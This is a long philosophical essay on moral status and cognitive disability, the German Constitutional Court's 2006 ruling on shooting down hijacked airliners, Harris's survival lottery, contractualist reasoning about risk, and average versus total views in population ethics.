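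Rawls included infants by counting capacities that will develop in due course. He admitted that people who permanently lack moral personality may present a difficulty, but he set the problem aside. Other philosophers have tried to include them. S. Matthew Liao, for example, proposes counting anyone who has the genetic basis for moral agency, even if injury or illness prevents that agency from ever developing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, this includes severely disabled infants, but it also includes almost all human embryos, which many people would find unacceptable. The proposal also requires us to decide which genomes contain this basis, and it is hard to see why anyone's equality should depend on that.

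In *One Another's Equals* (2017), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron keeps Rawls's range property but includes more in it, such as the capacities for reason, moral agency and love. He thinks profoundly disabled people are our equals because they share the human potential for such a life. When illness or injury blocks that potential, something has gone badly wrong for them, whereas nothing has gone wrong for a dog that can't reason.

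McMahan disagrees with Waldron about what counts as a misfortune. He imagines a chimpanzee that receives a treatment in infancy and grows up with the mind of a ten-year-old child. If brain damage then reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, it has suffered a terrible loss, although it is now normal for its species. McMahan therefore thinks the species norm is the wrong standard. The example shows that a being can be unfortunate without falling below the norm for its species, but Waldron can still insist that someone who falls far below the norm is unfortunate.

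### Sentience and the loss of a life

Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian and author of *Animal Liberation* (1975), rejects the search for something special about humans. On his view, any being that can suffer has interests, and we should give equal weight to equal interests regardless of whose they are. A severely disabled child's pain matters as much as equally bad pain in a professor or a pig. Singer calls ignoring the pig's pain because of its species "speciesism", and considers it a prejudice like racism.

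Sentience includes every human who can feel anything, but Singer does not think that every sentient being loses the same thing by dying. *Cognitive Disability and Social Inequality* explains that he follows Michael Tooley, who argued in 1972 that only persons, meaning beings aware of themselves as existing over time, can claim an interest in continuing to live. Singer holds that infants, most animals and some people with severe cognitive disabilities are not persons in this sense. If a hospital had one bed left, he could give their pain full weight and still think that saving a person mattered more.

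McMahan's theory is less abrupt. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the strength of your interest in living depends on how much good your future contains and how closely your present mind is connected to the mind that will enjoy it. A newborn may have eighty good years ahead but only a weak connection to them, because it will remember nothing of today and has no plans. People with the most severe cognitive disabilities may have weaker connections and less to look forward to. McMahan also thinks that persons above a certain threshold deserve equal respect, so killing someone with a short future is no less wrong than killing someone with a long one. Most of us are above that threshold, as we would expect, but infants and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities are not. McMahan has written about how hard such a threshold is to defend.

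Nobody in this debate thinks we may hurt severely disabled people for fun. The participants disagree about killing and about who should get scarce treatment, which is why their theories matter for triage. A disabled patient's sentience guarantees that their pain counts but leaves open whether their death counts as much as anyone else's.

### Species and what might have been

Some philosophers defend the ordinary view that simply being human is enough to matter morally. *How do we define what is human and what is not?*, published in *The Philosophical Salon*, argues for this view and says that recognizing it helps us overcome prejudice against disabled people. The main difficulty is explaining why being human matters. A species is a biological category, and biological categories such as sex and blood type don't normally determine how much someone's life is worth.

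Suppose also that a visitor from another planet was thoughtful, kind and afraid of dying. Hardly anyone would think we could kill her because she wasn't human. This suggests that having a mind like hers is enough for protection. Being human could be enough too, since there may be more than one way to qualify, but then we need to know what she has in common with a human being who has no such mind.

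In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), the American moral philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with the same mental capacities, because the human could have been a person if things had gone differently, while a dog, for example, could not. Kagan calls such a human a modal person, whose status is perhaps lower than an actual person's. He thinks that many people accused of speciesism really care about personhood, including personhood that was only possible.

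Singer and McMahan both replied that a mere possibility can't matter this much, and it usually doesn't. For example, a woman who could have become a surgeon if she had gone to medical school still isn't allowed to operate on anyone. Kagan can answer that moral status is not a qualification, and that we do feel differently about someone who missed out on a life they could have had. That feeling may be a reason for sympathy and extra help, but it is less clearly a reason for higher status.

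In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees. If a dog and a person have equally painful headaches, Singer thinks the headaches matter equally, while Kagan thinks the person's matters more because the person has a higher status. But people also differ in their mental capacities, so a hierarchy like this could rank some people below others. Kagan replies that moral rules have to work for creatures like us, who can't measure each other's minds precisely, so we need a small number of broad levels, with all ordinary people on the same one.

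This gives Rawls's range property a practical justification. What experts told the German court about doctors' mistaken assumptions also lends it some support, because a hospital that tried to grade its patients' minds would often get it wrong. But our being bad at measuring is a shallow basis for equality. If doctors had a perfect test, this argument would no longer explain why they shouldn't use it.

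### Relations to others

The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay draws on her experience of raising her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities. She argues that everyone is "some mother's child", who has needed another person's care to survive, and that we can't honour that care while treating the child as less than an equal. In her view, moral worth doesn't depend on a person's individual capacities. Kittay also criticizes philosophers who compare people like Sesha to dogs or pigs without getting to know them.

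That criticism deserves to be taken seriously whatever one thinks of her theory. Someone who rarely speaks or moves can have attachments and pleasures that a stranger doesn't notice, so philosophers may be wrong about how many people fall below their thresholds. But the criticism doesn't settle whether McMahan's argument is right in principle, because he can say it applies only to people who really lack the capacities, however few.

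McMahan also objects to basing equality on relations. Sesha's mother, like any parent, has strong reasons to protect her child. Other people don't have that relation to Sesha, and it isn't obvious that they have the same reasons. They should respect her mother's love, but if that is why they protect Sesha, they seem to be doing it for her mother's sake. An orphan whom nobody loved would also have less protection, despite the greater need orphans have for it.

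Kittay answers that even an abandoned child is someone's child. But a calf is also its mother's child, and she fed it too. To exclude the calf, Kittay needs to say that membership of the human community is itself a morally important relation, like membership of a family. Families do give us special duties to our relatives, but they don't make our relatives more important than other people. Häyry (2016), in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*, argues that neither Kittay's theory nor McMahan's can support its author's conclusions alone.

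### How wide the scope should be

A criterion low enough to include every human who can feel also includes many animals, and raising it enough to exclude those animals excludes some humans too. Adding a second criterion doesn't solve this problem. For example, if adults qualify because they can reason and infants because they will be able to, a man who will never reason could qualify only because he is sentient, and a pig would qualify on the same basis.

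There are three possible responses, and each has a drawback. Singer widens the scope to all sentient beings, which would require enormous changes in how we treat animals and would still leave some humans with a weaker claim to life. McMahan and Kagan allow that some humans have a lower status than others. Waldron and Kittay keep all humans equal, but they rely on a connection to humanity whose importance is hard to explain to anyone who doubts it.

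We should not give up human equality just because we cannot explain it. Most people are far more certain that a severely disabled child matters as much as anyone else than that only mental capacities could be relevant, so they can reasonably reject the claim about mental capacities. But their certainty doesn't show what else is relevant, and people in the past were just as certain about hierarchies that we now find appalling. Doubts about the basis of equality also give us more reason to improve our treatment of animals than to treat any human worse, because wrongly excluding someone who matters is usually a much worse mistake than being too generous.

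Future people will have the proposed features once they exist, so lacking them now is no reason to ignore them. If a builder skimps on a hospital's foundations and the building collapses in a hundred years, the patients inside will die just as today's patients would.

But some future people will exist only if we decide to create them. If a couple chooses not to have a child, no child is worse off. We can therefore include everyone who will ever live in the scope of moral concern and still deny any duty to create more people.

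## A hijacked airliner: killing some people to save others

A doctor who gives the last intensive care bed to Anna lets Ben die of his infection but does not kill him. Many people who would save five strangers rather than one would still refuse to kill one stranger to save five. An objective morality could therefore permit letting someone die for lack of a bed but forbid killing him to save others.

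Germany's parliament had to take a position on killing some people to save others after hijackers flew passenger planes into buildings on 11 September 2001. In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft in Germany, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed once he had got the telephone call to the United States that he wanted.

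Germany responded with the Aviation Security Act, which became law in January 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop the attack. The air force first had to try to warn and divert the plane, and only the defence minister or the minister's deputy could give the order to shoot. This applied even to a plane full of passengers.

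### Why the court struck the law down

Six people who often flew complained that the act let the state deliberately kill the victims of a crime. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed and declared section 14(3) void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006).

The judges gave two grounds. One was that the federal parliament had no power to pass the law, because the constitution, as they then read it, did not let the armed forces use military weapons when helping to deal with a disaster. The other was the right to life together with human dignity. Passengers on a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens to them, and the hijackers already treat them as objects. The court held that a state that shot the plane down would treat them the same way, because they would be "killed as a means to save others" and the state alone would have decided whether they lived.

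The court held that the constitution protects life and dignity equally however long a person has left, so the state can't justify killing the passengers on the grounds that they will die in a few minutes anyway. It added that nobody on the ground can be sure the passengers are doomed. A pilots' association had told the judges that interceptor pilots can't get close enough to see much, so the hijackers' aims can only be guessed at until the end. The passengers may also fight back, which is possibly why one of the four planes hijacked on 11 September crashed before reaching a target.

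Suppose a hijacked plane has 160 innocent people on board and is heading for a building with 1,000 people inside. If the minister orders the air force to shoot, the 160 die. If she waits, 1,160 people die if the hijackers mean to crash, and we can suppose that everyone lives if they don't. On average, then, more people die if she waits whenever the chance of an attack is above 160/1,160, or about 14 per cent. With only forty people in the building, the chance would have to be above 160/200, or 80 per cent. Uncertainty about the hijackers' intentions is a good reason not to shoot in a hurry, but it can't justify a ban that holds even when the minister is nearly certain of an attack, so such a ban has to rest on the argument from dignity.

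The judges also rejected the idea that passengers agree to such a risk by boarding, calling it a preposterous fiction. They likewise rejected the idea that people trapped in a flying weapon have become part of it. They accepted that the state must protect the people in the building, but only by means the constitution allows. Josef Isensee, a prominent constitutional lawyer, complained that their reasoning considered the dignity of those on board and ignored the victims outside. The complaint is serious because the people in the building are just as innocent and helpless.

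The court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an aircraft carrying only attackers, since this holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do, and they can save themselves at any moment by turning away. It also had no dignity objection to shooting down unmanned aircraft. It still struck down the whole provision, because parliament had lacked the power to pass any of it. Unmanned aircraft have since become the more pressing problem. According to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026), parliament voted on 26 February 2026 to let the armed forces shoot down drones, and Stemmler (2026), in *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, reported that the upper house let the change through on 6 March.

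The court did not decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway, or a pilot who obeyed it, would be guilty of a crime. It also left open whether citizens might have a duty to give up their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state and its legal order, because section 14(3) dealt with accidents and crimes, which don't threaten the state's existence.

### Using people and killing them

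Judges can cite a constitution, but a moral realist needs a reason that would hold without one. The moral view closest to the ruling is that there is a constraint on killing innocent people. Philosophers have explained this constraint in two main ways, only one of which fits the airliner case well.

The court's language comes from Kant, who said that we must never treat people merely as means. But it's odd to say that the air force uses the passengers, since it would shoot the plane down just as readily, and with far more relief, if the plane were empty. The man on the footbridge, by contrast, is used as a means because his body stops the trolley.

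Many philosophers express this difference through the doctrine of double effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, the doctrine forbids us to aim at an innocent person's death, whether as an end or as a means, but may allow an act that causes the same death as a side effect. It can permit an air force to bomb a military target even though some civilians nearby will die, but forbid it to bomb the same number of civilians to demoralize the population. Shooting down the hijacked plane looks more like bombing the military target, so someone who accepts double effect could allow what the court forbade.

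The court had a broader idea of treating people as objects, which included deciding for helpless people, without their say, whether they live. That is too broad to be the whole explanation. A bystander who switches the trolley also makes this decision for the one person on the side track, and in a way every doctor with one bed and two patients does too.

The court had a stronger argument when it said that the state would itself attack the passengers' lives, not only fail to protect them. On this account, the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save. That would explain why a hospital may leave Ben without a bed but may not kill him for his organs. But it doesn't explain every case either. Scanlon discusses a doctor who withholds a drug from a patient so that the patient will die and his organs can go to five others. The doctor only lets the patient die, but this still seems much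 worse than giving the drug instead to five people who need it.

Scanlon rejects double effect. He borrows a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson in which the trolley's side track loops back to the main line, so that the five survive only if the trolley hits the one person and stops. Most people would still switch the trolley, even though hitting the one person is now the means of saving the five. These verdicts are hard to reconcile, which is one reason to doubt that any single distinction explains when killing is wrong. It is a weaker reason to doubt that killing innocent people is wrong at all, since most of us are more confident that it is wrong than we are of any theory about it.

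### When a constraint leaves more people dead

*Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley 2013) describes a person who can prevent two others from each killing someone, but only by killing someone herself. Most of us think she must not do it. Consequentialists object that intentional killings of innocent people are bad, so other things being equal we should minimize them, even if that means committing one (Rawling, *Deontology*). The objection is stronger in the case of the airliner, because the hijackers are about to kill everyone on board as well as everyone in the building. The passengers, whom the rule against killing is meant to protect, will die even if the state follows it.

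The usual reply is that the constraint is agent-relative, meaning that it forbids each of us to kill but doesn't require us to reduce the total number of killings. Such a constraint is consistent, just as I can consistently promise to keep my own promises without promising to maximize promise-keeping worldwide. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why morality should include such a constraint when following it leaves more people dead.

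Frances Kamm explains why it might be wrong to kill one person even to prevent five killings by appealing to people's moral status. If it is wrong, then every person, including each of the five, is someone whom others may not kill for such a purpose. If it were permissible, nobody would have that status. The five would be more likely to survive, but they would be less inviolable. A critic can answer that they would also be easier to save, and that being someone whom others must save is a status too. Inviolability is an attractive ideal of respect, but someone about to die because of it can reasonably ask why it matters more than rescue.

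Consequentialists can also support a ban without believing in constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes indirect consequentialists, who judge rules or traits of character by their results and judge acts only by those rules or traits. A government allowed to shoot down passenger planes on suspicion could make terrible mistakes, so a rule against it might save lives in the long run. This argument is sensible for real governments, but it protects the passengers less securely than the court did, because it would fail if someone showed that the power saved more lives than it took.

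### Where to put a threshold

Few people would say that a constraint holds whatever the consequences. If the plane carried a weapon that would kill everyone in Germany, refusing to shoot would seem to show more indifference to everyone else than respect for the passengers. Rawling therefore distinguishes absolute constraints from threshold constraints, which forbid an act only until the consequences of obeying become bad enough. The view that constraints have such thresholds is called moderate or threshold deontology. Some critics doubt that it is deontology, but Cook argues in a thesis that it is, because the constraints still take priority.

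The threshold is hard to set. Suppose the air force may shoot down the plane with 160 passengers only if doing so would save at least 10,000 people on the ground. If the plane is heading for a stadium with 9,999 people inside, the air force must let them all die, but if one more spectator walks in, it may save all 10,000. Anyone who cared about the crowd would then have a reason to hurry another person into the stadium, which is absurd.

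The threshold is probably vague, like the line between a few grains and a heap, so the ten-thousandth spectator need not suddenly change what is permitted. But vagueness doesn't explain why the threshold lies roughly there and not at 500 or ten million. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore puts the threshold for torturing an innocent person so high that almost no real interrogator would reach it. This makes the exact figure matter less in practice, but doesn't justify it.

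A more promising idea is that the stricter duty decides what the state may do, both below the threshold and above it. Suppose the duty not to kill a person is a hundred times as strict as the duty to save one. Then the state may kill 160 passengers only to save more than 16,000 people, and it may kill one passenger to save more than a hundred. The threshold now rises with the number of victims, as it should, and we can see why it exists. But the ratio of a hundred is as hard to defend as the number 10,000 was. The method also adds up different people's claims, so the passengers' protection becomes a very large weight in a sum. This will not satisfy people who adopted constraints because they disliked such sums.

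The court left open whether citizens owe their lives to the state when its survival is at stake. If they did, a plot to destroy the constitutional order might justify shooting down the airliner, but saving office workers would not, however many there were. This threshold avoids picking a number, but it seems to rank a form of government above a city full of people and would need a very good defence.

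### The survival lottery

So far the passengers have had little to lose, because they would probably die anyway. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), John Harris imagines a case in which the person killed would otherwise live. Surgeons have perfected transplants, but there are no spare organs. Two patients, Y and Z, will die unless one gets a heart and the other gets lungs. The patients point out that the doctors could save them both by killing one healthy person, A.

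To make this fair, they propose giving everyone a number. Whenever doctors could save two or more patients with transplants but have no organs available, a computer picks the number of a suitable donor at random, and the doctors kill that person. Harris claims that this might increase everyone's chance of living to old age.

The arithmetic supports him if everyone faces the same risks. Suppose that in a society of a million people, 1,000 need a transplant each year, all of them die without one, and each donor saves two. Without the lottery, organ failure kills 1 person in 1,000 every year. With it, doctors kill 500 donors and save all 1,000 patients, which halves the yearly risk to 1 in 2,000. Over fifty years, the chance of dying from organ failure or the lottery falls from about 4.9 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

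Real people don't face the same risks. Peter Singer replied in *Utility and the Survival Lottery* (1977) that the lottery takes away the reward for looking after yourself, because someone who eats badly can always get a new heart from a healthier person. Suppose half the million live carefully and have only 200 of the 1,000 cases of organ failure. If the lottery takes 250 donors from each half, the yearly risks of death are:

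| Group | Without the lottery | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Careful half | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Careless half | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Everyone | 0.10% | 0.05% |

The careful people are now worse off, although the average risk has halved. If the careless people's organs are too damaged to use, all 500 donors come from the careful half, whose risk rises to 0.1 per cent. The lottery might also encourage more people to live carelessly, which would increase the number of patients and donors. Harris would exclude patients who brought their illness on themselves, but he admits that identifying them would be agonizingly difficult.

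These are good reasons for a utilitarian not to set up the lottery here. But they don't explain what would be wrong with it in a society where nobody could influence their risk, and most people would be horrified by it there too. Harris answers the likely objections on behalf of Y and Z. If we say that a donor has a right of self-defence, they reply that they have one too. If we say that the lottery treats people as interchangeable, they ask why A's individuality deserves more respect than theirs. The most important objection is that doctors would be killing A, but only letting Y and Z die. Y and Z reply that this assumes what we need to prove, that killing someone is worse than failing to save people when we could.

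The philosopher J. G. Hanink thought the difference might lie in what the doctors intend. Harris (1978) quotes him as saying that nobody can have A killed without seeking A's death, whereas a doctor can leave Y and Z unsaved without seeking theirs. Harris had anticipated this objection, writing that Y and Z don't want A dead and would be delighted to have artificial organs instead. But that reply would also excuse a man who set fire to an occupied house to keep warm, since he could say that he had nothing against the people inside. A surgeon who plans to take out someone's heart can't call the death a side effect, because it is too closely tied to the plan.

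Harris also rejects taking organs only from patients who are already dying, because their last days or weeks may be as valuable to them as a longer future is to others. The German judges likewise refused to give people less protection because they have little time left, but they concluded that the state may not kill such people, while Harris concluded that everyone should be in the draw.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

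The claim that the lottery is in everyone's interest is an argument from agreement, based on what people would accept if they didn't know whether they would be patients or donors. The same kind of reasoning strongly supported saving five people rather than one when nobody knew who would be the one, but here it appears to support killing.

The economist John Harsanyi made this reasoning exact. In his version, you choose a society behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being each of its *n* members. If their levels of welfare are *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, your expected welfare is the average, (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)/*n*. A rational person would pick the society with the highest average, which also has the highest total if the societies have the same number of people. If the lottery lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 and has no serious side effects, that person would join it.

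John Rawls also used a veil of ignorance, but he did not let the people behind it assume that they had an equal chance of being anyone. He thought they should pay special attention to the worst position they might end up in. That alone doesn't rule out the lottery, because the worst position in either society is dying young, and fewer people die young in the society with the lottery. But Rawls also gives priority to basic liberties, which include the integrity of one's body, and this priority does rule it out. He also thought that people shouldn't agree to terms they might be unable to keep, and hardly anyone chosen by the lottery could walk calmly to the operating theatre. Y and Z would find a society without the lottery hard to accept as well, though it wouldn't ask them to hand themselves over. Rawls was designing principles for a society's institutions, and did not mean the veil as a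 general test of which acts are wrong.

### Justification to each person

Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. There is no veil of ignorance, so we know who we are, and we take account of others because we want to be able to justify ourselves to them. Each person can object only on his or her own behalf, so one person's life comes before any number of headaches.

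The lottery is a hard test for contractualism, even though the theory sounds like exactly what A needs. A can object that he dies because of the lottery, and Y can object that he would die without it. Their losses are equal, so under Scanlon's own tie-breaking argument for saving the greater number, Z's claim decides the matter against A. If only the size of each person's loss counted, contractualism would support the lottery.

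If the airliner's passengers have only five minutes left, each of them loses five minutes if the air force shoots, while someone in the building may lose fifty years if it doesn't. The person in the building therefore has the strongest individual complaint, even if they are the only one there and the plane holds 160 people.

Scanlon can avoid both results because he doesn't measure objections only by loss of welfare. People can also object to how a principle treats them. He suggests that we may accept "that the positive value of saving others does not justify killing someone", which would make A's objection stronger than Y's. This is plausible, but it relies on the idea that killing people is worse than not saving them, which is what Harris asked us to prove. The idea fits contractualism well, since a particular person can clearly object to being treated as a store of spare parts, but contractualism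 doesn't prove it.

### Before and after the victim is known

Contractualists also disagree about whether to consider each person's objections before the outcome is known (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post). Everyone in Harris's society can welcome the lottery before the draw, but A can't welcome it afterwards.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Someone who judges by outcomes chooses the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children would die under the second, and each of them would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick looks at each child's prospects instead.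 If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, for every child, compared with 8 for the first. If we choose the second, we can therefore tell each family that we did what was best for their child.

That seems right, but Rüger thinks the reasoning has an implication that contractualists should reject. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces us to choose whether he shoots at the one weak box or the 25 strong ones. A shot at the weak box will kill the person inside. Shots at the strong boxes will leave the people inside permanently disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 rather than 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we must save her, because no disfigurement compares with a death. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. A shot at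 the weak box gives each hostage prospects worth (25 × 10)/26, or about 9.62. Shots at the strong boxes give each of them (10 + 25 × 9.5)/26, or about 9.52. On Frick's approach, we should let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger doesn't see why making the boxes opaque should make that acceptable.

Contractualists who judge principles only ex post, by the complaints of the people who end up harmed, would have to ban cars. In a large city, driving will kill some pedestrian this year even if everyone drives carefully, and that person's complaint is much stronger than anyone's complaint about having to walk. Fried (2015) presses this objection in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name and that the rest would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary risks. Scanlon originally judged principles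 ex post, but he has since changed his mind, partly because of Frick's work.

Some contractualists use both points of view, and two ambulance policies devised by Frances Kamm help explain why. One allows ambulances to speed whenever this saves five patients for every pedestrian they kill. The other forbids a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road if five patients would die because of the delay. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, although both save five people for each one killed. The difference is that the driver who doesn't brake can see the person she is about to kill.

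This mixed view lets us explain what is wrong with the lottery while accepting that it is a good bet. The lottery always ends with a surgeon facing a particular healthy person who doesn't want to die, whereas a doctor in a vaccination programme may never face a child she knows the vaccine will fail. Frick similarly requires each stage of a policy to be justifiable when it happens. The draw may meet this requirement, but the killing doesn't. The fact that A would have agreed last year is not a reason to kill him today, just as the fact that passengers boarded a plane is not a reason to shoot them down.

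Harsanyi can still fairly ask why anyone should prefer a rule that makes their own early death more likely. The best answer is that people can reasonably want more from each other than survival. They can also want their neighbours and their government not to treat their bodies as a resource, and accept some extra risk of disease in return. Whether this protection is worth the extra risk depends on how large the risk is, so a contractualist who gives this answer may end up with a threshold too.

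### What a constraint protects

A constraint against killing protects everyone in a way that adding up welfare does not. It protects Y and Z as much as A, since nobody may kill them for their kidneys. It protects people no less when they are old, ill or on a doomed plane. Unless the stakes pass a threshold at which the constraint gives way, it rules out killing a minority to benefit the majority, or killing everyone to make room for happier people.

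But a constraint against killing protects people only against what others do to them. On the hijacked plane, obeying it may give the passengers five more minutes and let everyone in the building die. In the hospital, it leaves Y and Z to die. A person can be hungry, ill and alone even if everyone obeys the constraint. The town council from the flood example would break it by diverting the river onto the farm to save the town, because that would kill the farmer. But if the river rose by itself and the farmer drowned because the council had built no wall around the farm, the council would not have broken the constraint. The council owed the farmer a warning and a place in a boat only if there is also a duty to help.

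## Removing the least happy people to raise the average

A constraint on killing limits what we may do to people, but it doesn't settle whether the world would be better without some of them. On the average view, only welfare per person matters, so it seems we could improve the world by painlessly removing anyone less happy than average.

Suppose nine people each have a welfare of 10 and a tenth has a welfare of 1, so the average is 9.1. If the tenth person dies in his sleep, the average rises to 10, even though nobody is better off and he has lost a life that was worth living.

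The average view still has some appeal. Grill (2023) points out in *The Sum of Averages* that a population with an enormous total of welfare may be flourishing or may just be very large, whereas a high average means that people are generally doing well. The average view also avoids what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius explains in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that the total view implies that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living, because enough lives with a little welfare add up to a larger total. According to Greaves in *Optimum population size*, nearly all the early economists who wrote about the ideal size of a population assumed some kind of average view. Few philosophers accept it now, though *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015) argues for it.

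### Averages at a moment and over a lifetime

*Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka 1982) distinguishes six average views, two of which matter most here. On the momentary average view, we average the welfare of everyone alive at each moment, then add up those averages over time. On the lifetime average view, we add up the welfare within each life, then average over everyone who ever lives.

The momentary view favours removing the tenth person. Hurka imagines a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one man enjoys 900. Maximizing the momentary average would require killing this man, even though the happiest people today reach only 10 on the same scale.

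*Climate change and optimum population* (Greaves 2017) describes people at every welfare level from 100 to 110, where even 100 is an extremely good life. On the momentary view, it would be better if everyone below 110 died as soon as possible, even if the survivors gained nothing. This conflicts with the strong Pareto principle, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. That principle is among the least controversial in ethics, so the momentary view looks hopeless as an account of which outcomes are better.

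A defender of averages can reply by averaging lifetime welfare over everyone who ever lives. Suppose nine people have lifetimes worth 80 and a tenth has a lifetime worth 40. The average is (9 × 80 + 40)/10, or 76. If someone kills the tenth person halfway through, when his life has been worth 20, he still counts as one of the ten, and the average falls to (9 × 80 + 20)/10, or 74, so his death makes things worse. Broome points out in *Climate Change and Population Ethics* that killing people doesn't remove them from the "timeless population", which includes everyone who exists at some time in history.

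There is an exception for someone whose remaining years would be so bad that they would make the person's life as a whole worse. That person's early death would raise the average, but it would also be better for them, and Grill adds that this doesn't mean anyone should cause the death.

The reply works only if we add up the welfare within each life. If we also averaged within each life, a man who had enjoyed 1,000 units a year and could expect 900 a year from now on would lower his own average by living longer. Hurka notes that this version would require killing him as well.

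### When other people gain from the death

The lifetime view gives no reason to kill people just because they are below average, but it offers less protection when a death makes others better off. The tenth person loses 20 by dying halfway through his life. If the other nine gain more than 20 in total, about 2.2 each, the average goes up. Suppose they divide his house and savings, and each gains 3. The average is then (9 × 83 + 20)/10, or 76.7, compared with 76 if he had lived.

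The total view gives the same result, as it must when the same number of people exist either way, since the total rises from 760 to 767. The tenth person is therefore at risk because other people's gains can outweigh his loss, not because he is below average. A much happier man who also had only 20 left to lose would be at the same risk if his neighbours stood to gain as much.

The reply has another problem. Broome observes that when a young person dies, the children they would have had disappear from the timeless population, along with all their descendants. Suppose the tenth person would have had two children with lifetimes worth 40 each. If he lives, twelve people have an average of (720 + 40 + 80)/12, or 70. If someone kills him halfway through his life, before he has children, ten people have an average of 74. The killing now raises the lifetime average even though it benefits nobody.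 A defender can point out that persuading him not to have children would raise the average further, to 76. But on this view, killing him is still better than leaving him alone.

A constraint against killing would forbid removing the least happy people, but the lifetime average view would still imply that their deaths could improve the world. *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) quotes a later paper in which Hurka calls it foolish to expect principles for comparing populations to be the only principles in a moral theory, and says we also need constraints, especially against taking the lives of existing people. But if lightning killed the tenth person before he had children, nobody would have violated a constraint, and the lifetime average view would still count his death as an improvement.

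### Having children and the ancient Egyptians

The lifetime view counts the dead in the average, which blocks the simple argument for killing the tenth person. But it also implies that a new life makes things better only if it is better than the average of all other lives, including past ones. Parfit objected that whether we should have children would then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

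Suppose we judge the world by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. A child born today will have a lifetime worth 60, and we believe that everyone else's lifetimes average 50, so the birth seems to improve the world. Then archaeologists discover that the ancient Egyptians were much happier than anyone had thought, and the average is really 65. By the same standard, the birth made the world worse, though the child is just as happy and nobody else is affected. It is hard to believe that whether parents should have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace the objection to a 1981 paper by Jeff McMahan and the Egyptian example to Parfit.

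People in the distant future matter in the same odd way. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, consider adding a professor in a rich country in 2020, whose life is very good by today's standards. If humanity's future is as long and wonderful as some people hope, her life lowers the average and makes the world worse. Hurka describes the opposite case, in which past lives each contained 100,000 units of happiness and future lives will contain only 90,000 because winter has disappeared. The best lives today contain 1,000 units, yet the lifetime view would require everyone to stop having children and let humanity die out.

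Leaving the dead out of the average doesn't solve the problem. Parfit imagined a disease that makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists who can produce only enough antidote for France. The French end up slightly worse off than if other nations had survived too. But they would have been the best-off nation for centuries, so the average for present and future people is higher if they alone survive. The average can therefore be higher when only a subset of humanity survives, even if nobody kills anyone and the survivors are worse off as a result.

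Grill tries to keep the Egyptians' welfare from affecting the result by averaging the lifetime welfare of the people born in each year and then adding up the yearly averages. Grouping people by birth year matters because if each life counted in every year it lasted, an early death could again count as an improvement. Suppose one person lives 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 90, and another could either live 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 50 or die at 70 with one of 48. The yearly averages would add up to 80 × 70 = 5,600 if the second person lived to 80, and to (70 × 69) + (10 × 90) = 5,730 if that person died at 70.

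Tarsney and colleagues reply that the Egyptians are no more relevant to a woman who lived at the same time in Mesoamerica, and could never have heard of them, than they are to us. Their other objection is more damaging. Suppose Ruth and Sam are born in the first year, with lifetimes worth 10 and 6, and Tom is born in the second, with a lifetime worth 2. The yearly averages are 8 and 2, which add up to 10. Now suppose Sam is born a year later and all three lives are worse by 1. The averages become 9 and 3, which add up to 12, so by this measure the world has improved even though everyone in it is worse off.

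Grill would use averages only for future people whose lives are worth living, and would value existing people in some other way. This restriction is sensible, and it means no longer using the average to judge whose death would be a loss.

### The total view and shared resources

On the total view, the original ten people are better than nine, because their total welfare is 91 rather than 90. The Egyptians' welfare doesn't affect this comparison, since each life adds its own welfare to the total regardless of the others. Killing someone with good years ahead can still count as an improvement if others gain enough, or if a happier person takes the victim's place.

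Suppose the ten live on an island with a fixed supply of food. Without the tenth person, the others would eat a little better, and each would have a welfare of 10.2 instead of 10. Their total would be 91.8, so the total view now favours nine people. The answer changes once each of the others would gain more than a ninth of a unit, because their combined gain would then exceed the 1 unit he loses.

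He might also catch the fish. If the others would fall to 9.8 without him, the total would drop from 91 to 88.2, so keeping him is better on the total view. His death would still be better on the momentary average view, because the average would rise from 9.1 to 9.8. To be worth keeping on that view, he would have to add at least 0.9 to the welfare of each of the others.

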